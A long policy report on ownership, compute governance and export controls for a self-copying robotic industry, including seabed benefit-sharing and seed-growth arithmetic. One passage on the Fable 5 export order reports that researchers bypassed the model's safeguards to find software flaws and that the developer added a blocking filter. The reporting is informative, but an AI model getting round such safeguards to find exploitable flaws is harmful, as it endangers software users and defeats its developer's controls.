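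The evidence on cooperatives is mixed. Mondragon, a federation in the Basque Country, has about 70,000 worker-owners and annual revenue of more than €11 billion, but one of its largest members went bankrupt in 2013. Garrido-Merchán cites an Italian study in which worker-owned firms paid about 14 per cent less than comparable firms but kept employment steadier. He also reports that about 80 per cent of cooperatives survive five years, compared with 44 per cent of conventional businesses. That figure comes from the British cooperatives' own association, and it doesn't show that becoming a cooperative would make a business more likely to survive.

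Cooperatives may find it harder to grow than to survive. On Binder's figures, a cooperative whose members vote to take half the output for themselves would within five years be a factor of four behind an owner who reinvested everything. A cap on large owners would protect the cooperatives, but Garrido-Merchán concedes he has no theory of how to win such rules against powerful companies.

### Who benefits from the seabed?

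Apart from the Windfall Clause, which is meant to benefit all of humanity, these schemes share wealth mainly within a country or among a group's members. Governments have already tried to agree on how the whole world should share an industry before it existed. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea made the seabed beyond national waters, and its minerals, the common heritage of humankind. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) explains that no state may claim any part of this seabed and that states must share the economic benefits equitably, with particular regard for developing countries. The International Seabed Authority, which has 172 member states, administers these rules.

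A company that wants to mine needs sponsorship from a member state and the authority's approval for its plan of work. Under the Convention, an applicant from an industrialised country proposes an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The authority then chooses one half to reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own planned mining company. The applicant has reason to divide the area fairly because it doesn't know which half it will keep.

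The Convention also capped nickel production from the seabed for an initial period, to protect countries that mined nickel on land. It required miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy similar equipment elsewhere.

Industrialised countries were the main objectors to these terms, according to the United Nations, and in 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that changed them. It removed the production cap and the compulsory sale of technology. The agreement's text, in ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, requires development on "sound commercial principles" and restricts subsidies. The Enterprise would have to begin through joint ventures, and states no longer had to pay for its first mine. The reserved areas and the principle of sharing survived, so industrialised countries had agreed to share some of the money from mining without handing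 over the means of production.

Nobody has mined the international seabed commercially, so there has been no money to share so far. The authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reports that its governing council again left benefit sharing and liability unresolved in March 2026. Delegates made some progress in July on rules against monopolies, but blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that the annual session ended without agreement on mining rules. By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause.

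The United States, which never ratified the Convention, is preparing to issue seabed mining permits under its own law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied through an American subsidiary to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that part of this area is covered by exploration contracts the authority gave to the firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga. The company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

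The rule about dividing a site could be useful for machines on the Moon or the high seas, where a company might have to prepare two equal sites and let an international body choose one. It would be much harder to apply to domestic factories, since no state regards its own factories as common heritage. The American permits suggest that a sharing agreement is weak if a country that can do the work alone stays outside it.

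### Goods, shares or a seed

Countries without a robotic industry could receive goods from an existing one, a share of its income, or a starter set of machines to build their own. Goods would help soonest and do the least to spread military capacity, but they would leave the recipient dependent on a supplier that could stop deliveries during a dispute. Free imports could also ruin the local farms and workshops that the country would need if deliveries stopped.

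Shares let a country choose what to buy, and they would grow in value with the industry. But the state where the machines stand could quickly make the shares unusable by freezing them, as Western governments did in 2022 with about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A poor country would have little defence against a similar freeze. It could reduce the risk by holding shares in industries based in several rival countries.

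A seed offers the most independence. If it started at a thousandth of the size of today's world industry and doubled every two years, it would match that industry in about 20 years. But governments may try to control its export, because its owner could make weapons with it and nobody could take it back after it had spread. Seeds also wouldn't make countries equal. If two otherwise equal countries doubled their industry every year, the one that received its seed five years later would have 1/32 as much industry as the other.

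A seed that needed imported processors would spread less military risk, but whoever supplied them could stop its growth. Local repair workshops, stockpiles of essential goods and shares in several foreign industries might be a better first step. Together, these would let a country survive for some time if its supplies were cut off, without giving it a fast-growing weapons industry. Governments of poorer countries might still refuse, with some justification, because richer countries would keep the machines and ask poorer ones to trust them.

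### What each principle recommends

People disagree about ownership partly because they have different ideas of what is fair. One view is that people who risk their money on a new industry deserve what it earns, which favours private ownership and low taxes. There is also a practical argument, since investors won't pay for factories they expect to lose. If only one venture in 20 succeeds and the others lose everything, the successful one must return 20 times its cost for investors to break even. Returns far above that are harder to defend as a necessary reward, especially when publicly funded research produced much of the underlying technology.

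If everyone has an equal claim on natural resources, as Paine argued, then ore, land and energy sites should carry a charge, with the proceeds paid equally to everyone. Mining is a small part of output now, so a charge on minerals would raise little at first. Resource charges could raise much more later if machines can copy themselves and workers are no longer scarce. Good land and energy sites would then be among the few things still scarce, and their owners could collect a growing share of all income.

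The principle of need would put food, shelter and medicine before further growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If an automated economy reinvested half its output, it would have to grow twentyfold before the other half was enough. At his rate of one doubling every 20 months, that would take a little over seven years, and he thinks it would be possible within about a decade of full automation.

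About 800 million people live in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them the full $3 would take under 1 per cent of present world output. The world could already afford this and hasn't done it, so greater output alone is unlikely to reach everyone who needs it.

Protection from domination means that no one can cut off a person's income or supplies at will. By this standard, the 999 shareholders without votes are badly off however large their dividend is. The principle supports votes, several independent suppliers and some local capacity, and it is a reason to oppose a single owner, whether private or state. These arrangements slow growth and cause some duplication, which someone who cares most about need may not accept while people are still hungry.

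A levy paid in voting shares to several independent public funds seems to satisfy more of these principles than the other proposals. Investors would keep a large part of what they built, the public would gain some control as well as income, and no single fund could run the industry. The funds would still need a legal duty to pay for a basic minimum, because they might otherwise reinvest everything. Within one country, a legislature could start the levy while the industry was small and its owners still depended on courts, customers and public land. Extending its benefits to foreigners would require the countries with the most machines to give up part of their lead.

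## How much of compute governance carries over to robots and factories?

A licence, a cap or a levy works only if officials can find an owner's machines, measure them and withhold something the owner needs. Governments have a similar problem with AI, and several have turned to compute governance, which regulates AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Robots need chips too, but the existing rules apply to large data centres and large training runs, and a robotic industry could grow considerably without either.

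### Why governments chose chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to control than the data, algorithms and people that AI also needs. Chips are detectable because the largest AI systems use tens of thousands of them, in buildings that draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. They are excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on for almost nothing. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up how fast each one runs.

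The fourth reason is that very few companies make these chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for making advanced chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia, an American company, designs over 90 per cent of the graphics processors (GPUs) that data centres use for AI, and the most advanced production depends on ASML's chip-printing machines. Sastry and colleagues add that AI chips are a small and distinct part of all computer chips, so a government can control them without restricting the chips in phones and laptops.

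Excludability has weakened most since then. C4ADS, a non-profit investigator, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia processors along smuggling routes through Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. American authorities believe that Chinese buyers have obtained billions of dollars' worth. A company that couldn't buy the chips could also rent time on them in a foreign data centre.

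### The law at the end of 2026

Training thresholds are the best-established tool. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The company doesn't need a licence to train the model. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would take roughly 13 months to perform that many operations.

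In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also uses the 10^26 threshold.

The same American order had required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. No general federal requirement seems to have replaced it. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report annually on matters such as energy and water use, but not on what their chips are used for. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

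An American rule that took effect on 19 November made customer checks much stricter. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 750 of them.

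The rule also applies when a data centre uses the chips to train or supply models for those companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A similar rule could therefore cover a model that controls robots. But the existing rule's legal basis is uncertain, because the Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing time was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had asked Congress for a law to extend its powers.

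The last tool checks where the chip itself is. A server at a known address sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner.

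NVIDIA (2026) introduced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in May. Installation was optional and the software could not switch a chip off, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. At the end of November, the company said that foreign firms renting out its AI chips would have to install it. The requirement covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

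This is still a company's condition of sale, not a legal duty. In March, a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none, but the bill did not require location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, under which periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough, and points out that an owner could move chips before an expected audit. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed it. The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

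Location checks were designed to catch smuggling, and a licensing authority would learn little about growth from them. A check could show that a robot had left its approved site, but neither the check nor a record of how heavily the robot's processor was used could show whether it had spent the day making washing machines or more robots.

### Robot parts against the same four tests

No published source seems to have applied the four properties to robots and their parts. The table's ratings for AI chips come from Sastry and colleagues. The others are informal judgements made for comparison, and some are based on little data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned the US Commerce Department that reliable figures on the supply and use of robots barely exist.

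| Item | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | High | High | High | High |
| Complete robots | Medium: large factories, but robots are easy to move | Medium: only before sale | Medium: easy to count, but output varies | Medium: four firms make about 75 per cent of industrial robots |
| Motors | Low | Low | Medium | Low: no reliable share |
| Precision gear reducers | Low | Medium | High | High for one type: one firm has about 80 per cent |
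| Rare-earth magnets | Low | Medium | High, by weight | High by country: China makes about 94 per cent |
| Machine tools | Medium | Medium: old ones last for decades | Medium | Low: China makes about a third, among many firms |
| Batteries | Medium | Medium | High | Medium: one firm makes 38 per cent of electric-car batteries |
| Electricity | High | High from a grid, low from the owner's generators | High | Low |

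Of a robot's parts, gear reducers, which turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint, come closest to chips as a point of control. CSET, citing testimony to a US congressional commission, reports that the Japanese firm Harmonic Drive Systems has 80 per cent of the market for the precision gears it makes, but the figure covers only that type. UBTECH says that over 93 per cent of its newest robot's supply chain is Chinese, which suggests that rivals can already make good enough substitutes. Gear production also has no equivalent of ASML's chipmaking machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

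The magnet figure is an International Energy Agency estimate for 2024. It means a single government could cut off most of the world's supply, but a regulator could not easily limit the cutoff to robot makers. If each humanoid needed three kilograms of magnets, China's expected output of 100,000 humanoids in 2026 would use 300 tonnes, while the world produces more than 200,000 tonnes a year. The rest goes into cars, wind turbines, headphones and many other products. CSET finds that nearly all suppliers of robot parts also sell to other industries. To find the robot makers' share, a regulator tracking magnets would have to inspect hundreds of harmless buyers for each relevant one.

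Electricity is the easiest item to measure, and a rapidly growing industry would need more of it every year. But that growth would also make data centres harder to find. Sastry and colleagues warn that an owner could hide one inside another industrial site, and an automated industry would have many such sites. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws about 25 megawatts. Adding one to an aluminium smelter that draws 500 megawatts would raise the site's consumption by only 5 per cent.

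No robot part scores well on all four tests, so a regulator would probably have to measure growth with one item and restrain it with another. Electricity and machine tools are better for measuring growth because all growth needs them, while gears, magnets and chips are better for restraining it as long as outside suppliers still make them.

### What robots need computers for

The amount of computing a robot needs depends heavily on its type. CSET's comparison lists one or more powerful on-board computers with AI processors for a humanoid, and a controller and a safety system for an industrial arm bolted to the floor. An arm that repeats a programmed movement can work without an advanced chip. Withholding advanced chips would therefore affect a factory of humanoids far more than a factory of arms, even if both made the same goods.

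A humanoid also has to correct its balance many times a second, so it needs some computing on board in case the network fails. Slower work, such as planning a new plant, simulating a design or retraining a model, can run in a distant data centre. On-board and remote computing give a regulator different kinds of control.

If a supplier ran the robots' AI only on its own servers, it could stop all the robots within minutes by cutting off access. It could not do this if the owner had a copy of the model on the robots or on a server in the factory, because the robots would keep doing the tasks they could already do.

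It is less clear whether the industry could keep growing. Zhang distinguishes AI agents that can replan when something unexpected happens from older factory software, which assigns work to machines only within rules its designers fixed in advance. An industry that lost its best models might fall back on the older software. It could then probably copy a plant it had built before on a similar site, but it would have more trouble with an unfamiliar ore or a new kind of breakdown. The effect of losing model access on growth would therefore depend on how much sites differed from one another.

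Refusing to sell new chips has the opposite effect, because existing robots keep working but new humanoids lack processors. The owner could stretch a small supply of chips by running several robots from one server. If one H100 could direct 20 robots, then 750 H100s (about the limit in the American rule) could direct 15,000, more than UBTECH plans to build in a year at its Liuzhou factory. A leak of chips too small to affect a race to train the largest AI models could therefore keep a robot industry supplied.

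Sastry and colleagues leave small devices out of compute governance to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users. They also expect that no single actor could control most of the computing power in devices such as phones. That expectation might not hold in a robotic industry. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot computer released in 2025, scores about 4,100 on the American rule's measure, roughly a quarter of an H100's score. An owner of a million robots with this computer would have as much computing power as about 260,000 H100s, spread across machines that data-centre rules don't cover.

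Robots' on-board computers would be poorly suited to training the largest models, which requires very fast connections between chips. But the robots could use them to run models they already had. A regulator could extend compute rules to on-board computers, but would then have to exempt household robots or track them in people's homes. A limit that applied only to owners of many thousands of robots would avoid most of this problem.

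### Many copies of a modest model

Training thresholds are based on the assumption that the models that took the most computing to train are the most dangerous. Training compute is a reasonable guide to the abilities of a general-purpose model, but a poor one to the size of an industry. OpenVLA, an openly available robot-control model from 2024, took roughly 10^23 operations to train, including those used to train the underlying language model, which is about a hundredth of the European threshold.

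Suppose that a better model also took 10^23 operations to train, and that each robot running it used 10^14 operations a second continuously. In a year, thirty-two robots would use as much computing as the training had, and a million robots would use about 3 × 10^27 operations, more than 300 times the European threshold. None of this would count towards the threshold, which covers only training, so the law would treat the model the same way however many robots it controlled.

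OpenVLA is far from able to run a factory, and a model that could do so might take far more than 10^25 operations to train. The company that trained it would then have duties under the threshold, but only for the model as a whole. The regulator would not learn how many robots had copies or whether those robots were building others.

A threshold on use would fit better. Sastry and colleagues think compute governance could help identify who has the most capacity for running models, although it works less well for small deployments. For robots, an owner might have to report when a single model, or several models under common control, directed more than a certain number of machines. Nobody appears to have proposed this for a self-sustaining industry, but it would at least count something that grows with the industry.

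### When the industry makes its own chips

Control through chips weakens as the industry learns to make its own, as does any limit that relies on an outside supplier. Sastry and colleagues expect a refusal to sell chips to encourage this. A buyer that can't get the best chips has a reason to use more lower-grade ones, and later to build its own supply chain.

Lower-grade chips would hamper robots that run their computers on batteries more than other robots. CSET gives a typical humanoid's battery as 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours. A Jetson Thor uses at most 130 watts, so a 3-kilowatt-hour battery could run the computer alone for 23 hours. If older chips needed ten times as much power for the same work, they would empty the battery in a little over two hours, even if the robot never moved. For a robot with a power cable, or one that took its instructions from a server in the same building, the owner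 would only have to pay for more electricity.

The best reply is that chip plants may be the last part of industry to become self-sufficient. An advanced plant needs extremely pure chemicals, near-perfect mirrors and lasers, and ASML's lithography machines. An industry could learn to produce its own steel, motors and bearings years earlier and still depend on a foreign chip maker for the chips in every new humanoid.

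This is a strong argument for controlling companies and countries that have no advanced chip plants. It is much weaker for a state that has them, or one with older plants and enough cheap electricity to make up for poorer chips. It also depends on chip making staying as hard as it is now. AI good enough to run mines and factories might help engineers build chip plants faster, although this would still require ASML's machines or a way to do without them.

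Even a company with no chip plant could stockpile processors before being refused more. If each processor weighs five grams, a million weigh five tonnes, and at one per robot they would be enough for an industry of 1,000 robots to double almost ten times. To keep this form of control, a government would have to ration processors while the industry was still small, before most people could see any reason for it.

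## What can export controls do about an industry that can copy itself?

Governments already use export controls to ration chips, magnets and precision machines between countries. These rules forbid certain goods, software or knowledge from leaving a country, or require a licence to export them. They normally work by reducing the number of goods that reach a rival. That is much less useful against a self-sustaining industry, because a rival that obtains a single seed can make the rest itself.

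### How a control works

Suppose an American company wants to sell a machine tool to a factory in Malaysia. It looks up the machine on a control list, which describes items by their technical performance. If the entry applies to Malaysia, the company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, where officials ask who will use the machine and for what. A machine that isn't on the list may still need a licence if the buyer is on a separate list of restricted companies, or if the seller knows the buyer plans a forbidden use.

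American export controls still apply to the machine after it is sold. If the Malaysian factory resells it to China, the resale is a re-export and may need American permission again. The American government also claims control over some goods that foreigners make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this claim.

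China wrote a similar rule in October 2025 but suspended it within a month. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export products containing more than 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth materials, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. American law usually covers a foreign product only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value.

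A restricted company can also buy through a subsidiary. The American Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies. But the United States reportedly agreed to delay it when China paused its October rules (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026, and Policy Risk's *Robots Invading?* lists a later notice extending the suspension.

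### What governments control in late 2026

The United States began its present controls on advanced chips and chip-making tools on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed some of them, so officials now review applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, according to the Federal Register. That ceiling rises with American sales, so if American purchases doubled every year, permitted exports to China could double too.

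Other rules have become stricter. The November 2026 rule on remote computing also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. It exempts buyers with American headquarters (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, owners of chips already installed abroad may need new permission if they start using them for restricted customers.

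Robot computers mostly fall outside these rules. Under the 2023 thresholds, a chip not designed or marketed for data centres needs a licence only if it scores at least 4,800 on the American measure of processing performance. Nvidia's Jetson Thor scores about 4,100.

The main agreement on exports of precision machine tools is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states agree on common control lists but issue their own licences. The lists include, for example, some five-axis milling machines that can return to the same position to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. This control doesn't apply to less precise machines, which might be good enough to make most of a seed's parts. China, which makes about a third of the world's machine tools, is not a member. Russia is a member and can block changes to the lists, because members decide by consensus.

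A few machines can matter a great deal. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine secretly sold large milling machines to the Soviet Union, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. American officials said the machines helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. The sale broke the rules of Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, but Western governments found out only after the machines had been in use for years.

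Since April 2025 China has required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, which make robots' motors small and strong. Antena 3 reports that the later truce with Washington left this requirement in force. China has paused only its wider rare-earth rules of October 2025, until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is on hold until 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

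Governments control complete robots least. The Wassenaar list covers robots specially designed for work around explosives, in intense radiation or at altitudes above 30,000 metres, but not ordinary factory arms or humanoids. Neither the United States nor China seems to have a general export control on them.

### Switching off a model

In June 2026 the United States used export controls against an AI model that was already on sale. Anthropic, an American AI company, had released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched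 off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same flaws and that the government's letter had given no details of the danger. It then trained a filter that, by its own account, blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

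The order took effect at once because customers used the model through servers that Anthropic or its partners could cut off. The order could not have recalled a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from a foreign computer. The control list no longer helps much either, because the November rule removed its entry for the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That entry was part of a wider January 2025 rule on AI exports that the government had never enforced.

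### Keeping foreign robots out

Export controls are meant to keep a capability from a rival, while tariffs and import bans protect a country's own producers or keep out equipment it distrusts. A foreign car maker loses income if it can't sell in America. Import limits would harm a self-sustaining industry much less, because it need not sell its robots.

The United States has nevertheless focused on robot imports. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation of robotics and industrial machinery under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The machinery included machine tools, industrial ovens and laser cutters.

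Georgetown's CSET told the department that no country has a complete robot supply chain. It called estimating American demand "nearly impossible", partly because robots have no standard list of parts, and warned that companies' announcements are a poor guide. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn said in 2011 that it would install a million robots by 2014, but it had only 40,000 by 2016. CSET also found that many robot makers manage with ordinary commercial batteries, cameras and microcontrollers, which go into many other products, as magnets do.

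On 28 October 2026 President Trump found that imported robotics threatened national security but imposed no tariffs. Instead, he ordered talks with trading partners and asked for a report within 180 days, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks*. In August he had already imposed a 100 per cent tariff on imported drones that weigh more than 25 kilograms or have certain sensitive capabilities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Bolsters National Security and Strengthens U.S. Supply Chains* (2026).

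The hesitation over robots makes sense, because American factories need foreign machines. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put American production of this equipment at about $86 billion in 2024 and found that it fell short of what the country needs. A tariff would encourage American companies to make more machines, but it would also raise the cost of the machines they need to do so. The president could choose subsidies instead, and Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) notes that the proclamation mentions a programme to encourage investment.

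A narrower restriction is already in force. In July the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve electronic devices before they go on sale in the United States, stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids. It feared that foreign powers could use them to spy or take control of them remotely. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that the restriction depends on where a company makes a robot, not on the company's nationality, although The Straits Times describes it as a bar on Chinese robots. Models approved before 28 July can stay on sale, and the Department of War can grant exceptions. The American Security Robotics Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating Chinese humanoids and other ground robots. None of these measures limits how many robots China can build for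 itself.

### What the controls have done so far

American controls have cost American companies a lot of business. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve and two universities, found that American suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent when the US government restricted their Chinese customers, a combined loss of about $130 billion. The suppliers did not quickly find other customers. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell from 95 per cent to almost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). American policy doesn't account for all of that fall, since Beijing had told its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

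It is less clear how much the controls slowed China. In 2024 the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In June 2025 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. But smuggling made up for some of the shortage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records.

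China has also tried to replace what it can't buy. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of a type of chip-printing machine that only ASML sells. The prototype could produce the light needed to print chips but had not made a working one, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. If they are right, the substitute will arrive more than a decade after the Dutch government first stopped ASML from selling such machines to China in 2019.

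China's magnet controls took effect much faster. Its magnet exports in May 2025 were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. European suppliers said in June that China had approved only about a quarter of their licence applications. Elon Musk said in April 2025 that the controls were also delaying Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, because China wanted assurance that the magnets had no military use. By August, with more licences approved, exports had recovered to above the previous year's level.

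The difference in speed comes mostly from stocks. A factory uses up magnets every week and may keep only a few weeks' supply, while a data centre can run the chips it already has for years. A self-sustaining industry that bought its magnets abroad would have to stop building robots within weeks if its supplier refused to deliver.

### When one seed is enough

An export control that stops 90 per cent of a rival's fighter aircraft purchases leaves the rival with a tenth of the aircraft it wanted. If it stops 90 per cent of a shipment of machines that can copy themselves, the tenth that gets through can grow to the full number in a little over three doublings.

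Suppose that a seed with 0.1 per cent of the exporter's capacity gets through. If it needs nothing from outside and doubles every year, it reaches the exporter's present size in about ten years. In general, a seed that starts with a fraction f of that size and doubles every T years takes

t = T log₂(1/f).

| Seed, as a share of the exporter's capacity | Time to reach the exporter's present size, doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
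|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 per cent | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.01 per cent | 13.3 years | 26.6 years |

When capacity doubles every year, stopping nine tenths of what would otherwise get through gains the exporter only 3.3 years. Slowing growth is far more effective. If the exporter could lengthen a 0.1 per cent seed's doubling time from one year to two, it would gain about ten years. To gain as much by shrinking the seed, it would have to keep out 99.9 per cent of it.

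These times are measured against the exporter's size today. If the exporter also doubles every year, it stays 1,000 times larger than the recipient. If a law limits the exporter to 20 per cent growth a year while the recipient doubles, the two are equal in about thirteen and a half years. A country that caps its own industry's growth for safety therefore has more reason to worry about a seed abroad. But even a recipient that never catches up could become dangerous, since a country with today's American capacity could make a great many weapons.

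The example also assumes that the seed is complete, but most leaks would be incomplete. A thousand smuggled robots could not keep copying themselves without the machines that make bearings. The exporter only has to stop one kind of machine that the recipient can neither make nor do without. NASA's hypothetical 100-ton lunar seed would weigh about as much as the contents of four shipping containers, which a smuggler could manage. But one of ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines weighs more than 100 tons by itself, so a seed that could make its own advanced chips would be far larger and easier to notice.

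A seed that still imports chips is much easier to contain. Suppose the exporter has a million robots, the seed has 1,000, and each new robot needs a processor that only foreign companies make. If smugglers deliver 2,000 processors a year and no robots wear out, the seed doubles twice, to 4,000 robots, and then adds only 2,000 a year. It would need about 500 years to reach a million. If robots last ten years and their processors are not reused, 2,000 processors a year can maintain only 20,000 robots, so the seed would never reach a million.

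This protection works only if smuggling stays small. If smugglers delivered 100,000 processors a year and no robots wore out, the seed would reach a million robots in about 16 years, only six years later than with unlimited supplies. The middle estimate for AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 is higher, at 140,000. Magnets would be harder to smuggle in such quantities because, at the weights assumed earlier, a million robots need 3,000 tonnes of magnets but only five tonnes of processors. But engineers can build motors without rare earths if they accept heavier or weaker ones, while a humanoid has no comparable substitute for a processor.

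A country that already has a large industry might not need any machines in its seed. China, for example, has its own mines, steelworks and makers of robots and machine tools. If it lacked only the AI to run them without people, it would need just a set of files that someone could copy in hours. Restricting exports of robots to China would then achieve almost nothing, and the exporter would have to protect its models from theft. Export controls on robots would matter much more for a country with ore and sunlight but few factories.

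### Does denial slow a race or start one?

Supporters of strict controls value the delay. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that well-enforced chip controls were the most important means of keeping China from matching the United States in AI, and that even a temporary American lead might become lasting. This reasoning is stronger for robotic industry, where a leader's advantage could double with each year of delay. A country without close rivals would also have time to stop for safety checks, though export controls don't require it to.

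Opponents of export controls think that denying rivals a technology makes them try harder to develop their own. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia contends America keeps its advantage by spreading its chips, though he also profits from selling them. *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that critics of the Fable 5 order said it had given Chinese developers time to catch up. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, so it can't have given them much time, but foreign customers also learned that Washington could switch off a product they relied on.

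The West has reacted similarly to the magnet controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Negotiations to Adjust Imports* (2026) describes a plan to agree with allies on minimum prices for processed minerals, so that cheap Chinese supplies can't ruin new producers. In July 2026 Trump also delegated the power to restrict American exports of recoverable minerals, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delegates Defense Production Act Authority* (2026).

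Experience suggests that countries can replace a restricted supply, but only slowly. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan paid for a new supply from Australia and reduced its dependence on China from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. That took more than a decade, and Suzuki still had to stop a production line in 2025. Export controls therefore seem to encourage a rival to build alternative supply chains, but they can also delay it for years while it does so.

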